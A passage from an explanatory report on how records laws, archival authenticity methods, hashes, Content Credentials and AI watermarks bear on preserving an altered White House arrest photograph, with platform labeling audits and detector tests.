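Another EU law helps a party prove that a stored file has not changed. *Regulation (EU) 2024/1183* (European Union, 2024) added rules on electronic archiving to the eIDAS Regulation, which governs electronic identification and signatures. *Article 45j Requirements for qualified electronic archiving services* (Better Regulation, 2024) requires providers of *qualified* archiving services to keep files durable and legible after the technology that created them is obsolete, while preserving their integrity and the accuracy of their origin.

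In return, the law presumes that a file in such an archive is intact and comes from its stated source for as long as the provider preserves it. LSTI's *What does eIDAS certification mean for a Qualified Electronic Archiving Service?* says this reverses the burden of proof, because an opponent must show that the file changed. LSTI certifies these services and so has a commercial reason to praise them, but the presumption does give their users a legal advantage.

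For an altered image, the presumption covers authenticity but not reliability. If a ministry deposited only a picture with false tears, a court would presume that the file was the one the ministry had deposited, but not that the woman had cried. If the ministry had instead deposited the camera file on the day of the arrest, before anyone edited it, that file would be strong evidence against every later version. The regulation doesn't specify which files ministries must deposit or require them to use a qualified service.

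### The UK, Canada and Australia

None of these three countries has an archives law written for altered images. They differ mainly in who can stop an official from destroying the original.

In the UK, the Public Records Act 1958 covers records in any medium, so photographs count. Departments must select the records worth preserving permanently and keep them safe, under the supervision of the Keeper of Public Records, who heads the National Archives. The department makes the first decision, and a press office could plausibly decide that a camera file was not worth keeping. Under a code of practice issued under the Freedom of Information Act 2000, public authorities should keep the information they need and protect its integrity. The Information Commissioner can recommend that an authority follow the code but cannot directly enforce it. The law protects an original more firmly once someone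 requests it, because altering or destroying requested information to prevent its release is a crime.

Canada gives its archivist much more power than the US does. Under the Library and Archives of Canada Act, nobody may destroy a government or ministerial record without the written consent of the Librarian and Archivist, whereas a US president needs only the Archivist's views before destroying a presidential record. The Librarian and Archivist can also demand the transfer of a government record at risk of serious damage or destruction. Standing consents let institutions discard short-lived records, so an official could still argue that a camera file was disposable because it was only a step toward the posted picture.

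The Canadian definition of a record excludes publications. A posted image may be a publication, but the unpublished camera file behind it would still be a record that could not be destroyed without consent. Library and Archives Canada can also collect samples of the public internet for preservation. It could therefore hold both images a historian would need, the altered one from the web and the original from the department.

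Australia's Archives Act 1983 comes closest to protecting the file itself. It makes it an offense to destroy or alter a Commonwealth record without the permission of the National Archives of Australia, unless another law requires it or it is a normal administrative practice. Saving an AI edit over a camera file would alter the record, but editing a copy would not, as under NARA's rules. The exception for normal practice weakens this protection, since agencies use it to clear out drafts and working copies. The National Archives of Australia advises agencies to manage information they create with AI as Commonwealth records, so the altered version should fall under the same law as the original.

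The table compares these rules with those for US federal agencies. "General rules" means that a records law covers the original but does not mention altered images.

| Jurisdiction | Duty to keep the original | Duty to label | Who enforces |
|---|---|---|---|
| US federal agencies | Usually, under general rules | None in records law | The Archivist and the Attorney General |
| California | First AI draft of a police report; not images | Yes, for police reports | No obvious enforcer; defense lawyers can ask for the draft |
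| Utah | None in the AI law | Yes, for police records; images uncertain | The head of the police agency |
| Washington State | General rules; firm once someone requests the file | No general duty; cities set policies | Requesters, in court |
| European Union | None in the AI Act; national archives laws apply | Yes, for AI deepfakes | National authorities; the European Data Protection Supervisor for EU bodies |
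| United Kingdom | General rules; departments select what to keep | No general duty | The Keeper supervises; the Information Commissioner handles requests |
| Canada | General rules; no destruction without consent | No general duty | The Librarian and Archivist |
| Australia | General rules; unauthorized alteration is an offense | No general duty | The National Archives of Australia; prosecutors |

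## How do archives judge whether a digital image is authentic?

When a records law works as intended, an image eventually reaches an archive, and an archivist has to judge whether it is what it purports to be. Archivists rely mainly on the file's documented history: who made it, when, in the course of what business, and whether anyone has changed it since. They can be nearly certain whether a file has changed since it reached the archive, but they often know little about the period before that, which is when officials alter pictures. A false photograph can therefore pass every archival test of authenticity, and readers depend on the archive to describe it accurately.

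### From forged charters to computer files

Diplomatics grew out of disputes over forged charters. In 1675 the Jesuit scholar Daniel van Papenbroeck questioned old charters on which Benedictine monasteries based their rights. The monks had kept the charters in their own archives, but this proved little because they stood to gain most from a forgery. Jean Mabillon, a Benedictine, replied in 1681 with *De re diplomatica*, a manual for testing a charter by its script, seal, wording and date.

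In the 1990s Luciana Duranti and colleagues at the University of British Columbia applied this method to computer files. According to *The Protection of the Integrity of Electronic Records*, they started from general premises about records and examined whether each still held for electronic records. Duranti later directed InterPARES, an international research project that began in 1999 and studied how to keep electronic records authentic over the long term.

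This work refines the distinction between authenticity and reliability, and separates both from accuracy:

- *Authenticity.* Duranti, in *Reliability and Authenticity*, holds that proof of authenticity shows only that nobody manipulated or replaced the record after its makers had finished it.
- *Reliability.* For Duranti this depends on whether the record is complete, for example with a date and signature, and on how strictly its makers controlled the way they produced it.
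- *Accuracy.* An accurate record has correct and precise content. Duranti (2007) lists accuracy separately, as part of a later and more detailed account of trustworthiness.

A trained police photographer who follows a written procedure produces reliable pictures, but if the camera's clock is wrong, the time recorded on each picture is inaccurate.

Authenticity depends on when a change happened. The weeping image is authentic as a record because someone added the tears before the White House posted the picture, making the edit part of the original post. If an archivist later replaced the crying face with Levy Armstrong's real expression, the picture would be more accurate, but the archived post would no longer be authentic.

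The weeping image remains good evidence of what the White House told the public, so Duranti's 1995 claim that authentic but unreliable records are "of no use to present and future users" is too strong. Under Duranti's own definition, a record can be reliable about one fact and unreliable about another.

### Evidence of identity and integrity

InterPARES's *Requirements for Assessing and Maintaining the Authenticity of Electronic Records* (2002) turned these ideas into tests that require an archivist to establish a record's *identity* and demonstrate its *integrity*.

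A record's identity consists of the details that distinguish it from other records. These include the names of its author, writer and addressee, its dates, the matter it concerns and its *archival bond*, which links it to other records from the same activity. For the weeping image, the author is the White House, the addressee is the public, and the matter is an arrest. The closest equivalent to the writer is whoever edited the picture, whom the White House has not named. The archival bond would connect the post to the file the editor worked from.

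A record has integrity if it is complete and uncorrupted in all essential respects, even if its bits have changed. InterPARES gives the example of an email, which can be kept as plain text if the names, date and content are intact, whereas a map must keep its colors and layout. A photograph is more like the map, because its visual detail is its content.

An archivist can presume that a record is authentic if the office that made it had good controls, such as limits on who could change files, audit trails and a rule about which copy was authoritative. The more of these conditions the office met, the stronger the presumption. If the presumption is weak, the archivist has to verify the record by comparing it with copies kept elsewhere, checking registers and audit trails, commissioning forensic analysis or asking a trusted third party. The journalists who overlaid the two arrest photographs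 used the first method.

If someone edits what a picture shows while still making the record, the InterPARES checklist does not clearly require a note of the edit. The checklist calls for a note of "technical modifications," but these are changes to a file's encoding or to the software that displays it. Archivists must also describe changes, but just those made after the record was first created. Only the archival bond, which connects the picture to its source, would lead a reader to the edit.

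### Four qualities and the federal controls

ISO's *Information and documentation* (2016), the current edition of the records management standard ISO 15489-1, lists four qualities of a record: authenticity, reliability, integrity and usability. Section 1236.10 of NARA's regulations, reproduced in eCFR's *Electronic Records Management* (2009), requires federal agencies to build controls for these qualities into their electronic systems. The regulations still cite the standard's 2001 edition, which lists the same four qualities. The table applies these qualities to an altered arrest photograph that an agency has filed without noting the edit.

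| Quality | Control that section 1236.10 requires | Does the altered photograph have the quality? |
|---|---|---|
| Authenticity | Protection against unauthorized addition, deletion, alteration, use and concealment | Yes, if the agency really issued it |
| Reliability | Full and accurate representation of the facts to which the record attests | Yes for the announcement; no for the arrest |
| Integrity | Complete and unaltered records, with controls such as audit trails | Yes, if nobody changes it after filing |
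| Usability | Means to locate, retrieve, present and interpret the record | Doubtful, because readers would misinterpret it |

The same section requires a control for *context*, meaning cross-references to related records that show the circumstances of each one. This is probably the best basis in federal regulations for requiring an agency to link an altered photograph to its original. An agency that kept the two files in unconnected folders would preserve the evidence, but readers would be unable to find it. The details can vary with an agency's business and legal needs, so an agency could still argue that a brief reference was enough. The regulation doesn't bind the White House Office, whose records fall under the Presidential Records Act.

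### One image through an archive

Many archives plan their digital work around the Open Archival Information System (OAIS), a conceptual model that leaves each archive to choose its own software. Space agencies led the model's development in the 1990s, with broad input from archives and libraries, according to Dublin Core, a metadata standards organization. The third edition, *Space Data System Practices* (ISO 14721:2025), warns that information is "more and more easily altered or faked."

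Suppose that NARA receives the weeping image with the rest of the president's records in January 2029. Under the OAIS model, its staff might handle the file as follows:

1. *Transfer.* The White House sends a *submission package* containing the image, the text and time of the post, and a list with a hash for each file.
2. *Hash check.* NARA staff compute the hash of the file they received and compare it with the list. If the two differ, they ask for the file again.
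3. *Metadata.* Staff create an *archival package*, which joins the image to its identifier, provenance, context, fixity information and access rights.
4. *Storage.* NARA keeps copies in several places and recomputes their hashes on a schedule. If one copy has decayed, staff replace it with a good one.
5. *Format migration.* Software may one day stop opening the image's format. Staff then convert the image to a newer format, keep the old file, and record who made the conversion, when, and how it affected the picture.
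6. *Access copy.* A reader receives a *dissemination package*, often a smaller copy of the image with its description.

All six steps could go perfectly without anyone noticing that the tears are false.

Migrating a file to a new format changes its bytes and therefore its hash, so staff must compute a new hash for the new file. If the conversion is lossless, they can also check that every pixel has the same value as before. The eCFR requires agencies that migrate records to keep each one linked to its metadata and to capture metadata about the migration itself.

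### What a hash can show

SHA-256, a common hash function, produces 64 characters for a file of any size. The table uses a strip of five gray pixels as an example, stored as five numbers from 0 (black) to 255 (white). The second row shows the strip after someone darkens only the first pixel.

| Pixel values | First 16 characters of the SHA-256 hash |
|---|---|
| 104, 101, 108, 108, 111 | 2cf24dba5fb0a30e |
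| 72, 101, 108, 108, 111 | 185f8db32271fe25 |

The numbers are also the computer codes for "hello" and "Hello," so anyone can check the result by typing those words into a SHA-256 tool. Changing one pixel in a 20-million-pixel photograph likewise produces an unrelated hash, and no known method can find a different picture with the same hash.

A hash comparison shows that an image file has changed, but not where or how much. It can't distinguish a new face from a harmless edit, since resaving a JPEG or removing the camera's embedded data also changes the hash.

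A hash also can't reveal changes made before someone first computed it. If NARA's earliest hash of the weeping image dates from 2029, it can prove only that the file has stayed the same since then. A hash that the White House computed when it posted the image, at 10:54 a.m. on January 22, 2026, would extend the proof back to that moment, but the tears would already have been there. Exposing the edit with a hash would require both a hash of the camera file and the file itself, because nobody can rebuild a picture from its hash. If the camera file disappeared and a copy later turned up on an agent's phone, an early hash could prove that the copy matched the original.

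The hash must also be stored where nobody who might change the picture can alter it. Someone who controls both can replace the file, compute a new hash and delete the old one. The National Academies' advice to NARA treats cryptographic techniques as basic tools for authenticity and integrity, and these depend on algorithms whose results nobody can feasibly forge. In a dispute over an official photograph, the proof is more open to challenge over whether someone independent holds the hash than over the algorithm.

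### Describing an altered official image

An archive should therefore preserve an altered official image exactly as the government issued it, describe it as altered and link it to the original. A catalog entry for the weeping image might look like this:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Title | Photograph of the arrest of Nekima Levy Armstrong, as posted by the White House |
| Issued | Official White House account on X, January 22, 2026, 10:54 a.m. Eastern |
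| Alteration | Crying expression and tears added before posting |
| Method | Not established; AI suspected |
| Evidence | Comparison with an earlier post; video of the arrest |
| Derived from | Pixelated photograph posted by Secretary Noem at 10:21 a.m. |
| Original | Camera file; location unknown |

The entry describes the alteration and the method separately because the evidence for them differs in strength. FADGI's *TCR4CAP* (2026), a draft from a working group of US federal agencies, offers shared terms for the method. *AI-assisted* covers changes such as color correction that don't intentionally or substantially alter meaningful content. *AI-modified* means that AI has materially altered content that still derives mainly from an existing source, and *AI-generated* means that AI produced most of the content. The weeping image is AI-modified if AI added the tears, but none of the terms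 fits if the editor painted them by hand. A catalog that recorded only AI involvement would then not show the falsification.

If the catalog entry for an altered official picture gives the evidence of alteration, readers can judge it for themselves. Archivists could object that calling the picture altered takes a political side, which is a real concern for NARA because the president can dismiss its head. But saying nothing also misleads readers. InterPARES treats an archive's description of a collection as a collective attestation that its records are authentic, and few readers know that this attestation doesn't cover whether a picture is true.

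Deciding whether to label the picture itself is harder. Printing "altered" across the preserved file would alter it again, but a label that appears only in the catalog description is lost when people copy the image without it. A reasonable compromise is to leave the preserved file untouched and add a caption strip below the image in the access copy.

### Why archivists may miss the alteration

The office that transfers an image might not disclose that it was edited. The Trust in Archives Initiative's *New Tools to Support Archives in the Age of Generative AI* (2026), a toolkit by archivists, archival producers and technologists, includes questions for archivists to ask before they accept material. It also has questions about material that archives already hold (Bedoya Huerta, 2026). An archive can decline a private gift if the donor won't answer, but NARA has to take the president's records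 whatever the White House says about them. Its staff can still ask the questions and record any refusal to answer in the catalog.

*Call to Action CAP for LAMs* (2026), a white paper for libraries, archives and museums, asks how an archivist could verify that AI has not distorted a photojournalist's pictures of a newsworthy event. A photojournalist can often supply the camera files, but a press office may have deleted its own, and under NARA's August memorandum the prompts it gave an AI tool may never have become records.

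Appraisal, the process of choosing what to keep, can also remove evidence of alteration. Archivists commonly discard near-identical frames, and two pictures that differ only in a woman's expression can look like duplicates in a page of thumbnails. Software that groups pictures by visual similarity could make the same mistake, though software that looks for identical hashes would treat the two pictures as different files and keep both.

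Modern collections are too large for archivists to describe every image individually. Archivists usually describe photographs by the series or the box, and a president's staff may leave millions of images. One sentence about a whole series would cover both the weeping image and thousands of accurate pictures. Archivists can reduce this problem without examining every file by writing individual entries for alterations that journalists or courts have already exposed, and by warning in the series description that the office altered some pictures before posting them.

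### When the custodian is the suspect

The British archivist Hilary Jenkinson made the classic case for trusting official custody in *A Manual of Archive Administration* (1922). He reasoned that officials write records to get their work done, so they have little reason to slant them for later historians. If responsible custodians have then held the records without a break, nobody has had an opportunity to tamper with them.

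Both parts of the argument are weak for a picture like the weeping image. A communications office makes images to influence people, so Jenkinson's assumption about motive doesn't hold. The assumption fits a camera file from an arrest better, though agents may also film with publicity in mind. Duranti (2002) concluded that an unbroken line of custodians no longer supports a presumption of authenticity for electronic records, because such records are easy to manipulate and are at risk whenever someone moves them between systems. InterPARES still requires unbroken custody once an archive has the records, but only as one of several conditions.

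Duranti was concerned mainly with fragile technology, but the doubt about the weeping image concerns its custodian. Until January 2029 the White House will hold whatever official evidence survives of how its staff made the picture, and it has the most to lose from that evidence. The monks accused of forging charters were in the same position, and Mabillon responded by testing the documents themselves. A digital file has no parchment or seal to examine, so the best substitute is evidence that the custodian never controlled. Copies that news organizations saved on January 22 can prove what the White House posted, and the husband's video can show that the tears were false, but neither can supply the camera file.

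Starling Lab, a research group at Stanford University, used outside evidence to authenticate a photograph that Christopher Morris took of a screaming soldier during the 1989 US invasion of Panama. The lab's *Preserving History in the Age of AI* describes how the team linked the picture to a large set of related images and documents, including papers on what the soldier, Sergeant Raymond Cabacar, did that day. A forger would have to fake all of these consistently. The method takes a lot of work per image, so archives can use it only for the most important or disputed ones.

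A cheaper method is to create the independent evidence at the start. InterPARES describes a "chain of preservation," a system of controls that begins when someone creates a record. An agency could compute a hash as soon as a photographer uploads a camera file and send it to NARA the same day. The agency would keep control of the photograph, and NARA could later determine whether the file it received was the one the photographer had uploaded. Content Credentials are meant to achieve a similar result by attaching a signed history to the file. The chain of custody that courts examine also starts early, when someone collects the item.

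### AI in the archive's own work

Archives also use AI on their own holdings, and NARA plans to use it for both preservation and access (Shakir, 2025, *NARA 2025 AI Compliance Plan for OMB Memorandum M-25-21*). Transcription is the least risky use, as long as the scan stays beside the text. NARA used handwriting recognition to build a name index for the 1950 census, and readers who doubted a name could check the page and submit a correction.

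Upscaling and colorizing are riskier because the result looks like the source. Upscalers add detail that the source lacks, and colorizing software estimates colors, such as that of a dress, from other pictures. The eCFR's rules for digitizing permanent paper records already describe even ordinary sharpening as a way to "create the illusion of greater definition."

AI can also change more than the user requested. The Quantum Record's *Genealogists Warn that AI Image Generators Threaten Historical Records* compares two edits of a portrait of Margaret Thompson from about 1885, both meant to convert it to black and white, adjust the contrast and remove spots. The Photoshop edit did only that. The edit by Google's Gemini, made in September 2025, also changed Thompson's mouth and nose, distorted an ear, altered the neckline of the dress and left out a brooch. This is one example from a model that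 Google has since replaced, so it is weak evidence of how often today's tools make such errors. But it is an ambiguous case under the FADGI draft. The user never intended to alter meaningful content, which suggests "AI-assisted," yet the tool materially changed the face. "AI-modified" is the better label, because a reader needs to know what happened to the picture, whatever the user intended.

These changes do little lasting damage if the source survives. The danger is greatest when an agency digitizes temporary photographic prints, because federal regulations (eCFR) let it destroy the prints once it has validated the scans. Agencies must capture all the information in the source and protect the scans from unauthorized additions. A scan with an invented jawline should be rejected under these rules, but only if the person checking it compares it with the print.

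Professional guidance is recent and mostly concerns how archivists use AI. The University of Virginia Library's *UVA Archival AI Protocol* requires certain AI projects to keep clear links from their outputs to the original items, a rule that would have exposed the missing brooch. Digital Humanities Now's *AI Preparedness Guidelines for Archivists* (2026) introduces advice on preparing collections for AI through careful documentation. The Society of American Archivists set up a task force in May 2026, and Clemens, Diaz and colleagues (2026) wrote in *Establish the AI Task Force (AITF)* that the society must establish guidelines on the use of AI.

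The most useful guidance for altered images that arrive from outside is the Trust in Archives Initiative's questions and the FADGI draft. The draft describes four levels of practice, from planning what information an archive needs to testing whether its checks work. At the highest level, an archive must decide in advance what to do when a check fails or gives no clear answer. That would help with the weeping image, since nobody outside the White House has established how its editor made the tears. The draft, dated August 26, 2026, may still change, and no federal rule yet requires archives to follow it.

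## Can signed metadata and watermarks prove where an image came from?

Signed metadata can prove which camera, program or organization signed a file and whether anyone has changed the protected parts since, but not that the picture is true. A watermark can show that someone used a particular company's AI tool, but a missing watermark proves very little. Both often fail in practice. Social media platforms strip most signed metadata from uploads, and journalists who checked the weeping image for Google's watermark three times got three different answers. For official images, the most useful step would be to sign the camera file when the picture is taken and keep that file.

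### How Content Credentials work

The main standard for signed metadata is Content Credentials, from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), an industry-led body whose members include Adobe, Google and Microsoft. Version 2.4 was current in July 2026, according to C2PA's *Content Credentials Deployment Guidance* (2026).

A Content Credential is a signed packet of information about a file, and it usually travels inside that file. C2PA (2025) explains its parts:

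1. *Assertions.* The camera or editing program writes statements about the file. Every credential must include a list of actions, such as "created" or "edited."
2. *Hard binding.* Another compulsory assertion holds a cryptographic hash of the file, so a later change to the hashed parts breaks the match.
3. *Ingredients.* If the file derives from other material, the program lists it. A *parent* is an earlier version of the picture, a *component* is something placed inside it, and an *input* is information such as the prompt for an AI tool.
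4. *Claim and signature.* The program gathers the assertions into a *claim* and signs it with a private key. Anyone who changes an assertion afterward breaks the signature.
5. *Certificate.* A certificate links the key to a signer, much as one links a secure website to its owner. C2PA publishes a *trust list* of the authorities whose certificates it accepts.
6. *Timestamp.* An outside service can confirm that the file and its credential existed at a given time. This step is optional.

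NARA's AI memorandum lets agency staff discard many prompts, but if software listed the prompt for an official image as an input ingredient, the published file would contain a record of it.

A reader checks a credential with a program called a validator. C2PA lists three results from the free public validator it recommends. *Valid* means that the credential is intact and matches the file. *Trusted* means that, in addition, the signer is on the trust list. The third result is *No Content Credentials found*. According to C2PA's technical specification, *Content Credentials*, the trust list covers authorities that issue certificates to hardware and software. A "trusted" result may therefore identify a camera or an editing program without naming the official who used it.

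### One photograph from camera to post

Sony's *Camera Authenticity Solution* describes a system in which a camera, such as one an agency photographer uses at an arrest, signs each picture at capture. Sony can also check that the subject was three-dimensional, to catch anyone who photographs a fake on a screen. As of December 2026, it works for still images but not for video.

A press officer then opens the picture in an AI editor that supports the standard and asks for a more frightened expression. When the officer exports the result, the editor adds a new credential that lists the camera photograph as the parent and records an AI edit. The office posts the picture. What a reader can learn from it depends on how the file was handled at each step.

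| What happened | What a validator shows | What the reader learns |
|---|---|---|
| The platform kept the credentials | Trusted, with an AI edit and a camera photograph as parent | Someone used AI to change a camera photograph |
| The platform stripped them | No Content Credentials found | Nothing about the picture's origin |
| Neither the camera nor the editor added any | No Content Credentials found | Nothing about the picture's origin |
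| Someone changed the pixels but left the old credential in place | An error, because the hash no longer matches | The file has changed since the signing |
| Someone edited the picture without recording it, then signed the result | Valid or trusted, with no sign of the edit | Who signed the result, but not what they did to it |

A reader can't tell whether a credential was stripped or never existed. The case in the last row is worse for official images, because the checker returns a reassuring result for a false picture. C2PA accepts that a file's history may have gaps and says people can still trust the file based on its latest signer. That is little help when the signer is the office whose honesty is in dispute.

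The agency must keep the full camera file even when the image's credentials record a complete history. A camera's credential can include a thumbnail, which might be enough to show that the subject wasn't crying, but it doesn't replace the original. C2PA advises software makers to create credentials only at significant moments, such as creation or export, so versions that the officer tried and abandoned inside the editor may leave no trace.

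### What a valid signature proves

If the White House had signed the weeping image, the signature would have proved that the White House issued it, but the tears would still have been false. According to *Authenticated Contradictions from Desynchronized Provenance and Watermarking* (2026), a valid signature ties the metadata to a particular key and shows that nobody has changed the metadata since, but does not certify that the metadata is true. In archivists' terms, a signature is evidence of authenticity but not of reliability. The same paper considers files that have both a valid credential for human authorship and an AI watermark. *Trustworthy synthetic visual media* (2026) treats such a conflict as a concrete reason for a reviewer to investigate.

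A signature on the arrest photograph would have confirmed who posted it, which nobody disputed. A full credential could also have recorded the tool and the source file. But the standard is voluntary, and an office that wants to hide an edit can leave the credential out.

Golaszewski, Krawetz and colleagues (2026), in *Verifying Provenance of Digital Media*, argue that the credentials can't yet be relied on even for who signed a file and when. The team, which includes a researcher at the National Security Agency, found several ways to defeat them:

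- *Time.* They replaced the timestamp on a signed image and validators displayed the new date without a warning, because nothing in the signed data refers to the timestamp.
- *Place.* Google's Pixel 10 Pro phone leaves location data outside the hashed part of the file. The team inserted a false location, and a validator that had passed C2PA's own certification displayed it.
- *Signer.* A photographer showed how to make a Nikon camera sign an AI image. Nikon revoked the camera's certificate in November 2025, yet months later one validator still rated the signature valid while another rated it invalid. Neither mentioned the revocation.

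They advise against using the system for journalism or legal evidence yet. C2PA adopted some of their suggestions in version 2.3, but they say version 2.4 addressed none of their remaining concerns.

C2PA's main answer is a conformance program, which 54 products from 31 companies had passed by May 2026. Golaszewski and colleagues reply that the program relies largely on what companies report about themselves. Their criticism matters most in contested cases. A forged time or place would rarely affect someone browsing an agency's photographs, but a defendant and the police may dispute when and where an arrest happened.

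### Watermarks and the weeping image

A watermark is a pattern in the pixels, too faint for people to see. Because it is part of the picture, it can survive copying that removes metadata. Google adds its watermark, SynthID, to images that its AI tools create or edit, and has marked more than 20 billion items since 2023, according to its *How we’re bringing AI image verification to the Gemini app*. A detector reports whether the pattern is present, but not who made the edit or which part of the picture changed.

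On January 22, 2026, journalists used this tool on the White House's picture. The Intercept's *Google’s AI Detection Tool Can’t Decide if Its Own AI Made Doctored* (2026) describes three tests, all through Google's Gemini chatbot:

1. The journalists uploaded the file from the White House's post, a cropped and re-encoded copy of it, and Noem's version. Gemini reported that Google's AI had probably generated or modified the White House file and the cropped copy, and that Noem's looked like the original. The Intercept published a story on that basis.
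2. After Google failed to reproduce the result, the journalists tried again. This time Gemini didn't mention SynthID. It called the White House image "an authentic photograph" and described Levy Armstrong as stoic, although the question concerned the picture in which she weeps.
3. Less than an hour later, Gemini invoked SynthID and reported that the image was not made with Google's AI.

Google never explained the discrepancy. The Intercept changed its original article and headline on January 24.

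Either the first result was a false alarm or the last one missed a real watermark, and nobody outside Google could tell which. The fault may have been in the chatbot rather than the watermark. *Warning* (Schenk, 2026), an analysis for Lead Stories, found that when users asked about a second file in a chat, Gemini repeated its result for the first. It therefore labeled some real photographs as AI and some AI images as real. Google told Lead Stories on July 16 that it had fixed the problem. This error might explain the "stoic" answer, but it doesn't obviously explain the first result, in which Gemini gave different answers for different files.

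Even a reliable negative result would have ruled out only Google's tools. EBU Spotlight, a verification service of the European Broadcasting Union, adds that heavy compression or editing can defeat SynthID, and that the detector failed to flag a photograph of a screen showing a Google AI image.

Other companies, including OpenAI, have since adopted SynthID, but a reader may have to try several checkers. In a small test for eWeek's *Google SynthID Helped Expose a Viral McConnell Deepfake*, Gemini recognized a cropped Google image but missed one from ChatGPT. OpenAI's checker missed Google's images and a screenshot of an image it had recognized in its original form.

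### Detectors that look for signs of AI

Other detectors need no watermark. They use patterns in the pixels to estimate whether AI made or changed a picture, so in principle they work on images from any tool. The commercial detector that *The New York Times* used on the two arrest photographs classified both correctly, but two pictures are too few to establish its error rate.

Companies' detectors have done badly when testers tried to fool them. In August 2026 Indicator, a publication that investigates digital deception, looked for detectors from thirteen companies, found six, and fooled all but one. General chatbots are a poor substitute. The Decoder reports that in a test by NewsGuard, a company that rates news sources, ChatGPT failed to recognize 92% of the fake videos made with OpenAI's own Sora tool. According to NewsGuard, Gemini did better with still images from Google's generator,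 identifying all five after testers removed the visible watermark. Neither OpenAI nor xAI, which makes the chatbot Grok, claims that its chatbot can recognize the company's own images.

In a large archive with few altered photographs, even a good detector would flag mostly genuine ones. As an invented example, suppose that 100 photographs in a collection of a million are altered, and that a detector catches 90% of altered pictures and wrongly flags 2% of genuine ones. It would flag 90 altered photographs and about 20,000 genuine ones, so fewer than one in 200 flagged pictures would be altered. An archivist could use such a tool to choose which pictures to examine first, but a flag alone wouldn't justify calling an official photograph false in the catalog.

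### Do platforms keep the evidence?

Credentials help readers only if they stay attached to a file after it is posted. In October 2025 reporters made a video with Sora, confirmed that it had credentials naming OpenAI, and posted it on eight platforms with default settings. The Washington Post's *We uploaded a fake video to 8 social apps* (2025) reports that all eight removed the credentials. Only YouTube disclosed that the video was altered or synthetic, in a description that viewers had to click to open.

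X was one of the companies the *Post* contacted about the results. The White House posted its picture on X three months later, so the copies journalists saved would probably have had no credentials even if the editor's software had added some.

A platform can also read a credential at upload, label the post and then discard the credential, so labeling has to be tested separately. Indicator posted 516 AI images and videos on five platforms in autumn 2025, and the platforms labeled 169 (33%). It repeated the audit in March 2026 with more than 200 items made with Google, Meta and OpenAI tools.

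Rijsbosch, Bekavac and colleagues (2026) used a wider range of tools in *Drowning in AI Slop*. On September 21, 2026, they asked ten AI tools for a realistic person walking down a street and got 17 files. They uploaded the files from empty accounts and checked for labels after 24 hours. The team's own checks could read AI markers in 15 of the files, but the platforms labeled only 36 of 59 uploads (61%).

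| Platform | AI posts labeled, Indicator, March 2026 | AI posts labeled, Rijsbosch and colleagues, September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Instagram | 14% (images only) | 82% |
| TikTok | About a third | 59% |
| YouTube | About half | 63% |
| LinkedIn | 67% | Not tested |
| Pinterest | 67% | Not tested |
| X | Not tested | 41% |

The two audits used different AI tools, so the columns don't measure progress exactly, but Instagram's rise is too large to be explained by the samples alone. X, where officials posted both arrest photographs, did worst in the September test, labeling only files from Grok, Google, OpenAI and the video company Runway. Labeling is also less consistent outside controlled tests. Rijsbosch and colleagues examined 500 public posts by hand and found platform labels on only a third of the deepfakes they identified.

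Part of the problem is that companies mark and read files in different ways. IPTC, which sets metadata standards for news photographs, looked at the March results and found that Instagram seemed to read IPTC's own AI tag but not Content Credentials, while LinkedIn did the reverse. OpenAI and Google used different versions of C2PA's standard, and Pinterest could read only OpenAI's.

Rijsbosch and colleagues also downloaded their posts where the platforms allowed it. Most of the metadata was gone, but Google's and OpenAI's checkers could still recognize their own signals. This slightly strengthens the last result in The Intercept's tests, since a Google watermark would probably have survived posting on X. The evidence is indirect because the team tested different files eight months later.

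C2PA's remedy for stripped metadata is to store a copy of the credential in an online repository. A watermark in the picture, or a *fingerprint* computed from its visual content, can then lead back to the copy. Fingerprints tolerate small differences, so C2PA recommends that a person review each match. This review is especially important for subtle alterations, because a fingerprint search on a picture with a changed face could return the credential of the genuine photograph. A careful reader would then discover the edit, but a hasty one would assume the altered picture was genuine.

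An agency that wants to preserve credentials should therefore keep the exact image file it uploaded. A copy it later exports from the platform may lack the credentials, even though the export would satisfy NARA's advice to capture the post.

### Which governments sign their images?

A few public bodies have started using or testing Content Credentials. The US Defense Department displays them on DVIDS, its public library of military photographs and video, according to C2PA. The Arizona Secretary of State has run a pilot. On October 6, 2026, UK Government Communications' *Content Credentials* announced a trial on some of the government's digital content and invited journalists and fact-checkers to inspect the files with free tools.

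Signing protects a government well against impostors, because a forger can't produce a ministry's signature for a fabricated photograph, but it protects the public much less well against the ministry itself. The UK announcement overstates what credentials can do when it says they let people check that content "has not been changed in a misleading way." Credentials can record that someone edited a picture, but only a person can judge whether the edit is misleading.

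A reader should also open the credential instead of trusting the Content Credentials logo. *Media Integrity and Authentication* (2026) points out that anyone can paste the logo onto a picture that has no credentials.

### Keeping signatures verifiable in an archive

Certificates expire, and a validator may then reject a signature that was valid when it was made. Golaszewski and colleagues describe an image from Arizona's pilot that passed validation in January 2025 but failed a year later, although the file had not changed.

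A trusted timestamp shows that the image was signed while the certificate was still valid. If the camera was offline at capture, the agency can add the timestamp later, but only before the certificate expires. C2PA also recommends storing proof that the certificate had not been revoked. With both, a validator can check the signature long after the certificate has expired.

Certificates on pictures in presidential records from 2026 may expire before NARA receives the files in 2029. White House staff would have to add the timestamps before the certificates expire, because an archive couldn't repair the files afterward.

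Archives would also need to change how they handle images. Camera raw files, which hold the sensor's unprocessed data, can't contain a credential, so the credential sits in a separate file that staff must keep with the image. When staff convert an image to a new format, they should name the old file as the parent in a new credential. Because validators give different results, an archivist should check the credential when an image arrives and save the result, with the name and version of the program used.

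The Library of Congress has run a group on these questions since January 2025. *New Community of Practice for Exploring Content Provenance and Authenticity* (Potter, Brador and Murray, 2025) describes its members as staff from government, libraries, archives and museums. The group had drawn up 14 possible uses, including handling credentials on incoming files, certifying copies for researchers and showing that a redacted record is authentic. A reader commenting on the announcement warned the group not to promise more than C2PA can deliver and mentioned simpler, more robust alternatives. The reply was that C2PA is one option and that the group would also document others. By April 2026, the group, which calls itself C2PA for G+LAM, also aimed to send feedback to C2PA so that the standard would better fit digital preservation (C2PA for G+LAM, 2026). So far it has produced plans and discussion,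 but no results from use on a real collection.

An earlier project, ARCHANGEL, did run a trial with working archives. Led by John Collomosse at the University of Surrey, it involved the national archives of the UK, Estonia and Norway. The team designed a hash based on what a video shows, so that it would stay the same when an archive converted the video to a new format but change if someone altered the footage. The archives recorded the hashes on a distributed ledger, a shared log with a copy at each institution, so that no archive could rewrite its own entries unnoticed.

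ARCHANGEL's approach addresses the risk of a custodian controlling both the file and its hash, and it doesn't depend on a camera maker's certificate. But like any hash, it can't detect an edit made before the archive received the file.

### Privacy and cost

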